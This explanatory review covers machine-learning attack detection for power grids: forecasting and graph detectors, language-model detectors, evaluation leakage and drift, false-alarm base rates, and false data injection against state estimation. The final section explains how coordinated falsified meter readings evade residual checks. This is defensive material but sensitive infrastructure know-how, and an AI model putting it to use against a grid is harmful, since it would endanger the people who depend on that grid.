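A forecasting detector predicts a reading and raises an alert if the actual reading differs too much from the prediction. *Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis and colleagues, 2026) compares two such detectors with seven supervised ones on models of the Swiss, Spanish and German transmission grids. The researchers used synthetic data, consisting of 20 years of hourly consumption that matches national averages and the output that an optimisation program would schedule for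 each power plant. They trained separate detectors for 33 hydroelectric, gas and coal plants.

The simulated attacker falsifies one plant's reported output. A plant running below half its capacity appears to be at full power, and a plant running above half appears to be off. Plants are often truly at full power or off, so neither reading is suspicious by itself. A detector has to check whether the reading fits the plant's recent output and what the other plants are doing.

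For the supervised detectors, the researchers falsified and labelled 10% of the hours. They scored the results with a variant of F1 that penalises a missed attack four times as much as a false alarm:

$$F_2 = \frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP + 4\,FN + FP}$$

*TP* is the number of attacks caught, *FN* the number missed and *FP* the number of false alarms. Gradient boosting and two neural networks, an LSTM and a simpler one, did best. The LSTM always missed fewer than 5% of attacks but raised false alarms in up to 12% of cases (apparently 12% of its alerts, since the study plots the figure as precision). Gradient boosting and the simpler network typically kept false alarms below 5% but missed more attacks. A method that gives each hour the label of the most similar hour in its training data did worse than the crude baseline. This fits the attack's design, because a falsified hour can look much like many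 genuine ones.

The two forecasting networks saw no attacks in training, yet their F2 scores were nearly as good. Their typical error was 6 to 7% of a plant's capacity, or about 13 megawatts for a 200-megawatt plant, so a report of zero stands out against a forecast of 150. They can also flag faults and attacks that nobody simulated. But the researchers tuned the alert threshold on the same on/off attacks, to catch falsifications of at least 50 megawatts, so a report only 20 megawatts from the truth would probably pass. A lower threshold could catch it but would also cause more false alarms.

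Adding the plant's output in the previous hour cut the forecasting error from about 20% of capacity to less than 10%, but adding electricity demand across the grid or the past output of other plants brought no improvement. The forecast needed only a day of the plant's own history and the current output of the others, which is 59 numbers for Switzerland's 36 generators. When up to three other Swiss plants sent false reports at the same hour, the average score barely changed, although an attacker who knew the state of the grid could choose plants whose false reports help to hide one another.

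This is good evidence that software can learn from a plant's context what is normal for it. The evidence is weaker for real grids, because an optimisation program schedules plants more consistently than people and markets do. Gillioz and colleagues say that further development should use real data.

### Using the map of the grid

Most of these detectors treat their inputs as a list. A *graph neural network* also uses the connections between the inputs. *Graph-Native Attention Acceleration for Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual graph, whose nodes are sensors, controllers and actuators and whose edges are communication links and physical interactions. In each round of calculation, every node combines its own data with its neighbours', so a second round brings in data from nodes two steps away.

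Suppose a substation reports a voltage of 0.96 times the nominal value, within the permitted range of 0.95 to 1.05. Its three neighbours report 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. If neighbouring substations normally differ by less than 0.02, a gap of 0.06 from the neighbours' average is suspicious. A detector without a map of the grid would first have to work out which of several hundred readings come from neighbouring substations.

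*Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) reports that such networks detect false data in large grids much better than conventional machine learning. The review *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes one that outperformed existing detectors on standard simulated grids with 14, 118 and 300 buses (the points where lines meet). The computation it needed grew only in proportion to the size of the grid. But the method relies on false readings being inconsistent with the readings around them, and an attacker may be able to avoid that inconsistency.

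A graph can also help locate an attack, which helps someone decide where to send a crew. *PTMTD* (2026) criticises a leading graph detector, GraphKAN, for sorting events in a transmission-protection dataset into 37 classes without identifying the relay involved. GraphKAN also builds its graph from network addresses and device roles rather than electrical relationships, and examines single moments instead of sequences. *PTMTD* proposes a detector that addresses all three problems.

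Combining network traffic with physical measurements helps tell an attack from a fault. If a breaker opens just after the current surges and no command crossed the network, a relay probably tripped it because of a fault. If a command arrived while the current was normal, someone switched the breaker. In the detector by Hoque and colleagues, all 34 features go into the same random forest, so a single tree can test both the traffic and the current.

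A detector that combines several data sources needs all of them to be available. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) uses data from an industrial testbed with four sources: the supervisory computer, the controller, the network and the physical process. The controller's records were available only 77.6% of the time, compared with 95 to 99% for the others. Hoque and colleagues dropped time windows that lacked one source, but a detector on a live grid needs a way to handle them, especially because an attacker might cause the gap.

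### What a score of 99.7% means

Published scores on grid-protocol datasets often approach 100%. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Deep Learning Model for Intrusion Detection in Smart Grid* (Alsaiari and Ilyas, 2025) tested a model that combines a CNN with an LSTM on two public datasets of labelled traffic. The model correctly classified 99.68% of DNP3 records and 99.70% of IEC 60870-5-104 records, and its recall on DNP3 was 99.95%.

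Attacks outnumber harmless records by about ten to one in these datasets, whereas most records in a real network are harmless. The DNP3 test had 2,000 attack records and 200 harmless ones, so a program that called everything an attack would be 90.9% accurate. The published precision and recall imply that the detector missed one attack and flagged 6 of the 200 harmless records, a false-positive rate of 3%. That rate would produce about 300 false alarms on the 9,900 harmless windows in the first section's example, more than the 198 from a detector with an F1 score of 0.46.

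Dokku, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient cybersecurity in smart grid ICS communication using BLAKE3-driven dynamic key rotation*, reported that six models, including a random forest and several kinds of gradient boosting, scored a perfect 1.00 on every measure with IEC 60870-5-104 traffic from Brno University of Technology. But they first applied "strategic transformations" to the normal data, which changed how its features relate to one another. The correlation between source and destination ports, for example, jumped to 0.75. If they left the attack records unchanged, a model could get a perfect score by recognising the transformation. The paper's more useful result may be that its random forest ran on a small, low-power computer that could fit in a substation.

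Detectors have reached such scores for years, so high accuracy on a dataset is not enough to show that intrusion detection is a solved problem. *Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection and Prevention System for IIoT Smart Metering Networks* (2025) lists nine detectors for smart-meter networks from 2016 to 2021. One from 2019 reached 99.99% accuracy and one from 2021 reached 99.95%, but the list records a validation strategy for only one of the nine, and for neither of these two.

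### Language models that read traffic

In 2026, several research groups published tests of language models as detectors. They turned network traffic or measurements into text, then either trained a small model on labelled examples or gave a large one instructions.

Wijethunga, Hassan and Sohrabi (2026), in *FDIFormer*, trained small language models on GOOSE messages written out as text and tested them on attack scenarios kept out of the training data. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Their best model, GraphCodeBERT, which was pretrained on program code, scored 0.595. XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, scored 0.604 using features designed by experts. Scores varied by about 0.12 between rounds of testing, so the 0.009 difference is too small to show that either is better. The language model saved the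 work of designing features but did not improve detection, and both scores are far below those from tests that mix all scenarios together.

Saber, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays*, studied relays that protect large transformers. Such a relay compares the current entering the transformer with the current leaving it and disconnects the transformer if they differ, so false measurements can cause it to disconnect a healthy one. The researchers simulated about 50,000 faults and attacks and converted 20 milliseconds of current readings from each into text. DistilBERT, a language model small enough to run in a substation, detected 97.62% of the attacks in under 6 milliseconds each and never mistook a real fault for an attack. Mistaking a fault for an attack would be dangerous because the detector can block the relay's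 command and leave a faulty transformer connected. A neural network given the numbers directly detected 96.98% of the attacks, so converting them into text gained less than one percentage point.

Large models need no training on the utility's data. Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a short description of each message in Modbus, a common industrial protocol. The instructions explained what the fields mean, gave a few examples and set out principles, such as treating unexpected commands as critical and irregular timing as suspicious. They compared the results with those of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program that had trained on labelled data:

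| Dataset | Detector | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC Modbus 2023 | GPT-4o | 98.4% | 96.3% |
| CIC Modbus 2023 | LightGBM | 97.6% | 88.2% |
| LeMay | GPT-4o | 98.2% | 100% |
| LeMay | LightGBM | 99.9% | 100% |

GPT-4o's lead on the first dataset is uncertain. The published scores imply that about 41% of the messages in its test were critical, compared with about 20% in LightGBM's, although Kong and colleagues describe a single shared test set. On the second dataset, neither detector missed anything, but GPT-4o raised about 25 times as many false alarms as LightGBM. The descriptions leave out the values inside the messages, so neither detector could check whether a reported voltage was plausible.

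GPT-4o took a median of 0.91 seconds per message and cost $0.42 to $1.42 per 1,000 messages. A network with 100 messages a second carries 8.64 million a day, which would cost roughly $3,600 to $12,300 to process. Newer models may be faster, cheaper or more accurate, but a utility would still have good reason to send a language model only the messages that a simpler detector has flagged.

The more distinctive benefit is a written record for the analyst. GPT-4o lists the parts of the message behind each decision. When Kong and colleagues removed those parts and asked again, the decision changed in 73% of cases, and in 95% of cases where the original answer was "critical", so the record usually points to something that affected the decision. They propose the model as an aid to human review and do not let it block traffic or issue commands.

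Results are weaker when the model has to find an attack spread over many log entries. In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (2026), one language model summarises each user's activity as risk indicators, and a second searches the sequence of summaries for attacks. Its best F1 scores were 0.64 and 0.51 on two collections of general security logs, beating the method it replaced, especially on the second collection. Neither collection comes from a power grid. Logins and account changes were among the clearest traces of the Kyiv intruders, so a test on a utility's own logs would be valuable.

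### What companies have installed

Companies already sell software that learns a baseline of normal traffic, such as the Nozomi Networks system for substations. The evidence for the graph networks, power-plant forecasts and language models described here comes from simulations, testbeds and recorded datasets.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many utilities use AI for intrusion detection, because most cover all industries with operational technology (OT). Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports on a survey that Nozomi sponsored with another security vendor. Of the respondents, 87.7% were using, testing or planning to use AI for OT security, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one function. Threat detection was the most common use, at 33.8%, followed by network monitoring and anomaly detection at 31.5%. Only 5.0% had AI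 agents in production. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) finds that 87% of utilities expect AI to improve their cybersecurity, though this figure doesn't show how many already use it.

Many companies do not yet collect the data that a machine-learning detector needs. According to SANS Institute's *2024 ICS/OT Cybersecurity Survey Reveals Significant Progress* (2024), the share of respondents with monitoring designed for operational technology rose from 33% in 2019 to 52% in 2024. That figure includes monitoring without any machine learning. In the institute's 2025 survey, only 12.6% of respondents said they could see every stage of an attack on their industrial systems. The largest gaps were near the controllers and the physical equipment, where a detector would need to check for false readings and unauthorised commands.

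## Why test scores overstate performance in a control room

Detectors often do worse on a live network than in published tests, because test data may contain near-copies of the training data and usually contain far more attacks than a real network does. Both problems bear on the second premise, which requires a tolerable error rate as well as good detection. Hoque and colleagues, whose random forest was an example in the last section, measured the effect of near-copies on grid data. Their results also include the numbers needed to calculate the effect of the extra attacks.

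### What the Hoque study tested

Hoque and colleagues used three sources of data because none had everything they needed. The public recordings described earlier, which pair network traffic with electrical measurements, lack a map of the grid. Simulated grids with 14 and 118 buses include a map, which let the researchers falsify measurements in physically possible ways. Captures of real IEC 60870-5-104 traffic contain no electrical measurements, but they show how a detector performs on a protocol that utilities use.

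The tests that keep the data in time order use the paired recordings. These recordings contain 1,529 windows, which together cover less than 13 minutes. A forest of 300 decision trees sorts the windows into six classes: harmless operation, password guessing, a backdoor, a reverse shell (a connection that the victim's machine opens to the intruder), ransomware and false data injection.

### Leakage and drift

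Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training data. In shuffled five-fold cross-validation, researchers randomly divide the windows into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group. Neighbouring windows of the same attack have nearly the same packet counts and currents. Each of a test window's two neighbours has a four-in-five chance of being in the training data, so about 96% of test windows have at least one neighbour there (1 − 0.2²). The detector can then classify a window by its resemblance to that neighbour, without learning anything general about the attack.

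Drift is a change over time in normal behaviour that makes a trained detector less accurate. If a utility connects a solar farm, the flow on nearby lines may reverse at noon, and a detector trained before the connection may flag the reversal every sunny day. CISA and its partner agencies list drift in models of the physical process as a significant risk of using AI in operational technology. Besides causing leakage, shuffling the data before splitting it into training and test sets hides drift, because the training set then includes samples from every period.

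Hoque and colleagues tested the same forest in four ways:

| Test | Training and test data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Windows dealt at random | 0.96 |
| Time-blocked | Unbroken stretches of time, each the test set in turn | 0.93 |
| Rolling | Everything before a cut-off, then the next 15%; eight cut-offs | 0.88 |
| Final hold-out | The first 75% of each recording, then the last 25% | 0.80 |

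The fall from 0.96 to 0.93 shows the effect of leakage. In a time-blocked test, the model still trains on data from after the test period, so the test only partly exposes drift. In the other two tests, the model trains only on earlier data. The researchers conclude from the lower scores on these tests that drift accounts for more of the drop than leakage does.

The 0.80 comes from a single split with 381 test windows. The rolling scores range from 0.77 to 0.97, so 0.88 is the fairer estimate. The rolling scores tended to fall as the cut-off moved later, even though the forest had more data to learn from, which is what drift would produce. But this drift occurred over minutes and may reflect an attack changing as it proceeds. It doesn't show how a new season or a rebuilt substation would affect the scores.

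The researchers then ran four other types of model through the shuffled and rolling tests, and all of them fell too:

| Model | Shuffled | Rolling | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-delay neural network | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| Simple neural network | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.07 |

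The time-delay network reads each window together with the four before it, which gives it more chances to match a near-copy. It has the best score on shuffled data, so a utility that chose by that score would buy it. But its score also falls the most when the test keeps the data in time order, and it drops to third place. The top four models differ by only 0.03 in the rolling test, which is less than the forest's score varies from one period to another, so these data give little reason to prefer any of them.

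The drop is sometimes smaller. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) made a similar comparison on CIC-IDS2017, a collection of office-network traffic. Its random forest, trained on the earliest 70% of the traffic and tested on the rest, detected 99.5% of known types of attack, compared with 100% when the traffic was shuffled first. The false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%, which means 60% more false alarms.

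Unfamiliar attacks reduced detection much more than the passage of time did. When the researchers left one type of attack out of training and then tested the forest on it, average detection was 76% with shuffled data and 70% with data in time order. For a convolutional network, the averages were 26% and 18%. The forest's near-perfect score therefore applies to attacks that resemble its training examples, but the main argument for learned detectors is that they can catch attacks nobody has seen before.

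The paired recordings have another flaw, which time-ordered tests cannot remove. Each of the six classes comes from its own session. If the network happened to be busier on the day of the ransomware recording, the forest could recognise the session instead of the ransomware. The two features it relied on most, packet count and total packet length, could easily reflect such a difference. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat even their lower scores as an upper bound.

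One remedy is to never split a recording between the training and test sets. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this by putting 80% of the recordings of each attack in the training set and the rest in the test set. These grid data can't be divided this way because they have only one recording of each attack.

Such problems are common in research on industrial systems. Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, examined 18 studies, mostly surveys, that together cover 83 datasets. They found that random splitting of time-ordered data was a recurring weakness. None of the 18 studies reported tests on a continuous stream of data, which is what a control room receives. Only 15.7% of the datasets came from operational systems.

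Researchers can also leak information from the test data by using it to choose the alert threshold. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) calls this a form of data snooping, because a utility installing a detector has no labelled data from future attacks.

### Why most alerts are false even when the detector is good

A fair test can still mislead if it contains too many attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) explains the problem with a medical example. In it, a test is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

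The general formula is Bayes' theorem. If *b* is the base rate (the share of cases that are attacks), *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real at a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms are real. With one false alarm per 1,000, only 2% are. A detector that flags only 70% of the intrusion records, at the lower false-alarm rate, still has 58% real alarms, so false alarms affect whether an alert can be trusted far more than missed attacks do. Axelsson doubted that any detector could keep to one false alarm per 100,000 records while catching at least half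 of the attacks.

The detector that Hoque and colleagues ran on real IEC 60870-5-104 traffic flagged 2.4% of harmless windows. These windows last two minutes, so an eight-hour shift has 240 of them and brings about six false alarms. Recall was 0.87 for replayed messages, though far lower for falsified values. Suppose that one window in 10,000 contains a replay attack, which is about one every two weeks:

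$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.87}{0.0001 \times 0.87 + 0.9999 \times 0.024} \approx 0.0036$$

That is one real alert in 277. In the test itself, 637 of the 7,107 windows contained attacks. The same recall and false-positive rate give very different results as attacks become rarer:

| Windows that contain an attack | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|
| 9%, as in the test | 78% |
| 1 in 100 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.5% |
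| 1 in 10,000 | 0.36% |

In the last case, perfect recall would raise the share of alerts that are real only to one in 241, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to one in 139. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one harmless window in 11,500. The 2.4% false-positive rate may also be too low, since it comes from cross-validation rather than a time-ordered test.

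The base rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and a utility with one attack window a year would get about 6,300 false alarms for that one window. But an intrusion usually lasts longer than one window. The Kyiv intruders were active on a server linked to the control network for more than two weeks. If an intrusion leaves traces in ten windows and the detector catches each with probability 0.3, it will raise at least one alert in 97% of cases, provided the windows are independent. A utility can therefore raise the threshold, accept a lower recall per window and still catch most long intrusions. This doesn't help with a single malicious command, or with an attack that leaves no trace in the data the detector reads.

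Control room operators can learn little about their workload from a percentage alone, and Kampourakis and colleagues advise researchers to also report false alarms per unit of time. In its guidance, CISA asks infrastructure owners to understand how false positives compare with "the base rate of true positives", according to Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems*.

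### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Axelsson expected that if only a small share of alerts were real, a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alerts, even when there were few enough to investigate. Researchers now call this alert fatigue or alarm fatigue, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) still lists the base-rate problem as a main cause.

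Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 staff of security operations centres and interviewed 21. Twelve of the 20 surveyed agreed that most detection systems raise an overwhelming number of alerts, and four disagreed. One interviewee put false positives at 99% and said analysts "still have to look at them". Most false positives were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the detector correctly matches a condition that has an innocent explanation. One company sells a piece of furniture called a drop table, which is also a database command for deleting a table, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The distinction between benign triggers and detector errors may help explain why analysts in an earlier study did not consider false positives a significant problem.

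The same paper recounts the 2013 theft of credit card data from the US retailer Target. A detection tool flagged the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on, but the security centre in Minneapolis did not act. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that most centres avoid automated decisions that could disrupt business, because false positives have destroyed their trust in the tools. A high false-positive rate therefore weakens the case for letting a tool respond to attacks as well as detect them.

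Experimental evidence on the effect of false alarms is mixed. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 participants, recruited largely through a university, each judged 50 alarms about logins from two distant cities. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and only a third of the alarms its median member escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group. But the two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught.

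The mix of real and false alarms also roughly accounts for the drop in correct escalations. The first group escalated about 78% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. At those rates, someone given 7 real and 43 false alarms would escalate five or six real ones and eight or nine false ones, so about 40% of their escalations would be correct. The second group averaged 42%, so its members were apparently no worse at judging an alarm. But an hour is too short to show the effect of months of false alarms.

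The same paper cites an experiment in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails once these were so rare that 99% of emails were harmless. With one real alert in 277, 99.6% of the grid detector's alerts are false. The paper also reviews experiments in which people who were told that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its alarms. An operator who did the same with the grid detector would ignore nearly every alert. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this pattern the cry-wolf phenomenon, in which frequent false alarms lower trust, slow reactions and make people less likely to respond.

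Analysts also make mistakes on alerts that they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 security centre employees real alarms from their own centre. The employees made the correct decision in 83% of cases but could rarely justify it correctly. So human review filters false alarms imperfectly, and a record of past decisions may not explain why they were made.

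Control rooms already have many alarms. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that new devices and sensors have increased the number of alarms in distribution control centres, and that operators are overwhelmed or ignore alarms as a result. Six more per shift would add little to the total. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes tests in which refinery operators and pipeline controllers faced 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes, after an earlier study had found no effect below ten.

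However, operators often have a practised response to a process alarm, whereas a security alert starts an investigation. If each investigation takes 20 minutes, six alerts take up two hours of an analyst's shift. Those six come from a single monitored stream of traffic, and a utility that ran the same detector separately at 50 substations would get about 290 alerts a shift. Hoque and colleagues say that sustained false alarms at the rate they measured would risk fatigue, and that a usable system needs a substantially lower rate.

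### What reduces false alarms, and what it costs

**Correlating alerts** means judging them together instead of one by one. A new administrator account or a stopped log might each be routine, but both on the same server in one day deserve attention. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that scores each alert by its severity, its rarity, whether it recurs at regular intervals, and how many other alerts and types of alert affect the same machine or user. Across eight datasets, the method ranked a real alert above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for ranking by severity alone and 50% for chance.

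The method needs no training data and little computing power. Some security centres that adopted this approach report large gains, such as 80% fewer alerts, but Uetz and colleagues call these reports anecdotal. Their own data come from an office network and testbeds, not from a grid.

Ranking alerts also cannot overcome a very low base rate by itself. Suppose a cut-off keeps 90% of real alerts and removes 80% of false ones. The share of alerts that are real rises from one in 277 to one in 62, but operators no longer see a tenth of the real alerts. Attacks that raise only one alert are the most likely to be missed, so ranking helps an intruder who acts rarely and on many different machines.

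A detector **abstains** when it passes an uncertain case to a person. Hoque and colleagues measured certainty by the share of the random forest's trees that agreed. The least certain 20% of windows contained 88% of the forest's errors, and leaving them out raised macro-F1 from 0.956 to 0.993. This result comes from cross-validation on the paired recordings, so nobody knows how much of the gain would remain in a time-ordered test. On the real grid traffic, abstaining raised macro-F1 only from 0.75 to 0.79.

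Each window that a detector declines to classify takes up an analyst's time. If a detector that works on two-minute windows abstained on 20% of them, an analyst would have to examine 48 in an eight-hour shift, eight times the number of false alarms that caused the concern. Abstaining makes the automated decisions more reliable only because it leaves the hardest cases to the staff whom automation is supposed to replace.

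A utility can respond to drift by retraining the detector on recent data. The rolling test already includes a form of retraining, since it trains a new forest at each cut-off on everything recorded up to then, and the average was still 0.88. More frequent retraining might do better, but someone has to confirm that the new data are free of attacks. Otherwise the detector may learn an intruder's activity as normal, which also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the data. The utility then has to test each new version before relying on it.

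Tuning a detector to one substation can remove many benign triggers, because the detector then need not flag that substation's usual oddities. Analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues tune their systems by learning what is normal on a network, adjusting thresholds and reviewing recurrent alarms with the customer. These adjustments go out of date whenever the network changes. At one centre, analysts spent time investigating a flood of unfamiliar traffic from a newly installed security tool, which the networking team sitting next to them knew nothing about either.

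Every exception added to silence a false alarm can also let a real attack pass unnoticed. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that these exceptions accumulate in sets of detection rules and stay there. Removing them safely requires someone who remembers why they exist and knows whether the reason still holds. Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts do most of this tedious configuration themselves.

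## False measurements that agree with the physics

A detector can only find an attack that changes the data it reads. The second premise therefore depends on what a utility measures as well as on its software's error rates. In false data injection, an attacker falsifies measurements to mislead the control room about the state of the grid. One false reading usually contradicts the others, but an attacker who falsifies several together can make them consistent.

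### How state estimation finds a bad reading

A control centre collects more readings than it needs to work out the state of its grid, and the surplus helps it find faulty meters. Suppose lines from two power plants feed a town. Meters on the lines report 40 and 60 megawatts, and a meter in the town reports a load of 100. If the town's meter fails and reports 120, the readings no longer add up.

Real meters always have small errors, so software has to decide how large a mismatch is suspicious. State estimation uses this model:

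$$z = Hx + e$$

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the quantities to estimate and *e* the meter errors. The matrix *H* gives the readings that perfect meters would produce for any state of the grid, and engineers derive it from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. In the example, *x* consists of the two line flows:

$$\begin{pmatrix}40\\60\\120\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix} + e$$

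The software picks the estimate *x̂* that makes the squared differences between actual and calculated readings as small as possible, giving more weight to more precise meters. With three equally precise meters, it estimates flows of 46.7 and 66.7 and a load of 113.3. Each reading differs from its estimate by 6.7 megawatts. These differences are the residuals, and their combined size is

$$\lVert z - H\hat{x}\rVert = \sqrt{3 \times 6.67^2} \approx 11.5$$

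The software reports bad data if this number exceeds a threshold. If meter errors have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, a threshold of 2.6 causes false alarms in about 1% of cases, so 11.5 clearly indicates bad data. But all three residuals are the same size, so the software cannot identify which meter is wrong. With more meters, the faulty one usually has the largest residual, so the software discards its reading and estimates again.

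### Why consistent errors pass

Suppose an attacker reports a load of 120 and also changes the second line's reading from 60 to 80. The line readings of 40 and 80 add up to 120, so the residual is zero. Operators may reroute power to relieve a line that is not overloaded. An attacker could also report 60 when the line carries 80, which might hide a real overload.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid that uses the linear model above. Suppose the attacker wants to shift the estimated state by *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The estimate then moves by exactly *c*, and the two changes cancel:

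$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The residual does not change, including the part caused by ordinary meter errors. In the example, *c* adds 20 megawatts to the second line, and *Hc* adds 0, 20 and 20 to the three readings. A lower threshold would not help, because it would flag the falsified readings only when it would also have flagged the true ones.

### What the attacker has to know and control

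The attacker needs to know *H* and control the right meters. In large grids, a few meters can be enough because each bus connects to only a few others. On a standard model with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually falsify one chosen value by changing 10 meters.

In a longer version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) report that an attacker who could pick the most useful meters needed between 55 and 140 of them to falsify ten chosen values without disturbing the rest. An attacker with access to a random selection needed 30% to 70% of all meters for a reasonable chance of success.

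*H* also changes whenever a line fails or is shut down for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in protected substations. Liu and colleagues conclude that real-world constraints strictly limit such attacks, which "do not pose immediate threats to our power grids".

That judgement is now 15 years old, and both obstacles may be lower than they seem. In later simulations, attackers inferred the necessary relationships from recorded measurements, without a map of the grid. Intruders also don't have to visit any substations if they can change readings on a computer that stores them. In Ukraine in 2015, intruders reached the operators' workstations, although they used them to open breakers, a much simpler way to cause a blackout. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues,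 2026), written for a task force of the engineering society IEEE, lists false data injection first in its catalogue of threats.

Partial knowledge can make an attacker easier to catch. Hoque and colleagues simulated attackers who could make only some of their false readings consistent. These attackers were easier to detect than one who crudely changed a single reading, because they made large, inconsistent changes. The linear model is an approximation, and many control centres use a more accurate nonlinear one. Attacks designed with the linear model got past the nonlinear check only when the attacker knew roughly half or more of the grid's layout.

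An attacker who controls too few meters can still exploit the tolerance for ordinary errors. In the example, a false load of 104 with no other change gives a residual of 4/√3, or about 2.3, below the threshold of 2.6. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, an attacker could introduce small errors into most values this way, but considerably larger ones into a few on the 300-bus grid.

### What each detector could observe

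A machine-learning detector might be expected to find what the residual check misses, but it needs suitable inputs. On real IEC 60870-5-104 traffic, the random forest tested by Hoque and colleagues read only message headers, which do not contain the reported values. Its recall for each type of attack was as follows:

| Attack | What the intruder does | Attack windows | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked reports | Stops messages from arriving | 65 | 0.98 |
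| Replay | Resends old messages | 105 | 0.87 |
| Man in the middle | Alters messages between two devices | 207 | 0.35 |
| Masquerade | Poses as a legitimate device | 148 | 0.32 |
| Changed value | Puts a false value in an ordinary message | 112 | 0.11 |

The first two attacks disturb the traffic itself. The other three mainly change what the messages report, and the detector missed most of them. The detector's false-positive rate was 2.4%, so even a recall of 0.11 is better than random guessing. Some of these attacks evidently left traces in the headers as a side effect.

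The researchers also tried a model that scores how unusual the commands in each window are. None of the attacks introduced new types of command, and only the man-in-the-middle attack raised the score. An intruder who avoids such side effects would presumably be even harder to detect.

When the forest missed a window that contained altered values, its confidence that the window was harmless was below 0.7 in 91% to 96% of cases. A utility could check windows with confidence this low against physical measurements, but that would be practical only if few harmless windows also scored below 0.7.

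A second experiment, on a simulated 14-bus grid, tested which data each attack requires. The researchers gave a detector network features, the residuals from state estimation, or both. They set each version to flag about 5% of harmless cases and then measured its recall:

| Input | Disturbed traffic, true measurements | Inconsistent false values | Consistent false values | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
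| Network features | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.059 |
| Residuals | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.062 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.062 |

Combining the inputs let one detector catch both the disturbed traffic and the inconsistent values. It did not help detect consistent false values, which all three versions flagged about as often as harmless data. The average residual was 0.0039 both in normal operation and under the consistent attack, compared with 0.068 for inconsistent values. The network features were also simulated, so the first row is weaker evidence than the results from real traffic.

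### What a better model cannot recover

Suppose an attack and normal operation produce the same range of inputs, each equally often. Whatever formula the detector applies to them, it must then raise alerts equally often in both cases:

$$P(\text{alert} \mid \text{attack}) = P(\text{alert} \mid \text{harmless})$$

Recall therefore equals the false-positive rate. The detector can reach a recall of 0.90 only by also flagging 90% of harmless cases. More training data or a larger neural network changes the formula the detector applies, but not the inputs it receives.

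A detector that reads only headers cannot check whether an attacker has falsified the values. If it also reads the values, it can catch a false line flow of 80 megawatts by comparing it with the other line's flow and the town's load. If the attacker has falsified those readings to match, the detector needs other evidence.

A new sensor can provide that evidence, so adding one can help when improving the model cannot. If a separate meter at the second power plant shows an output of 60, a line flow of 80 is impossible, and a one-line rule can flag it. The attacker would have to falsify the new meter's reading as well.

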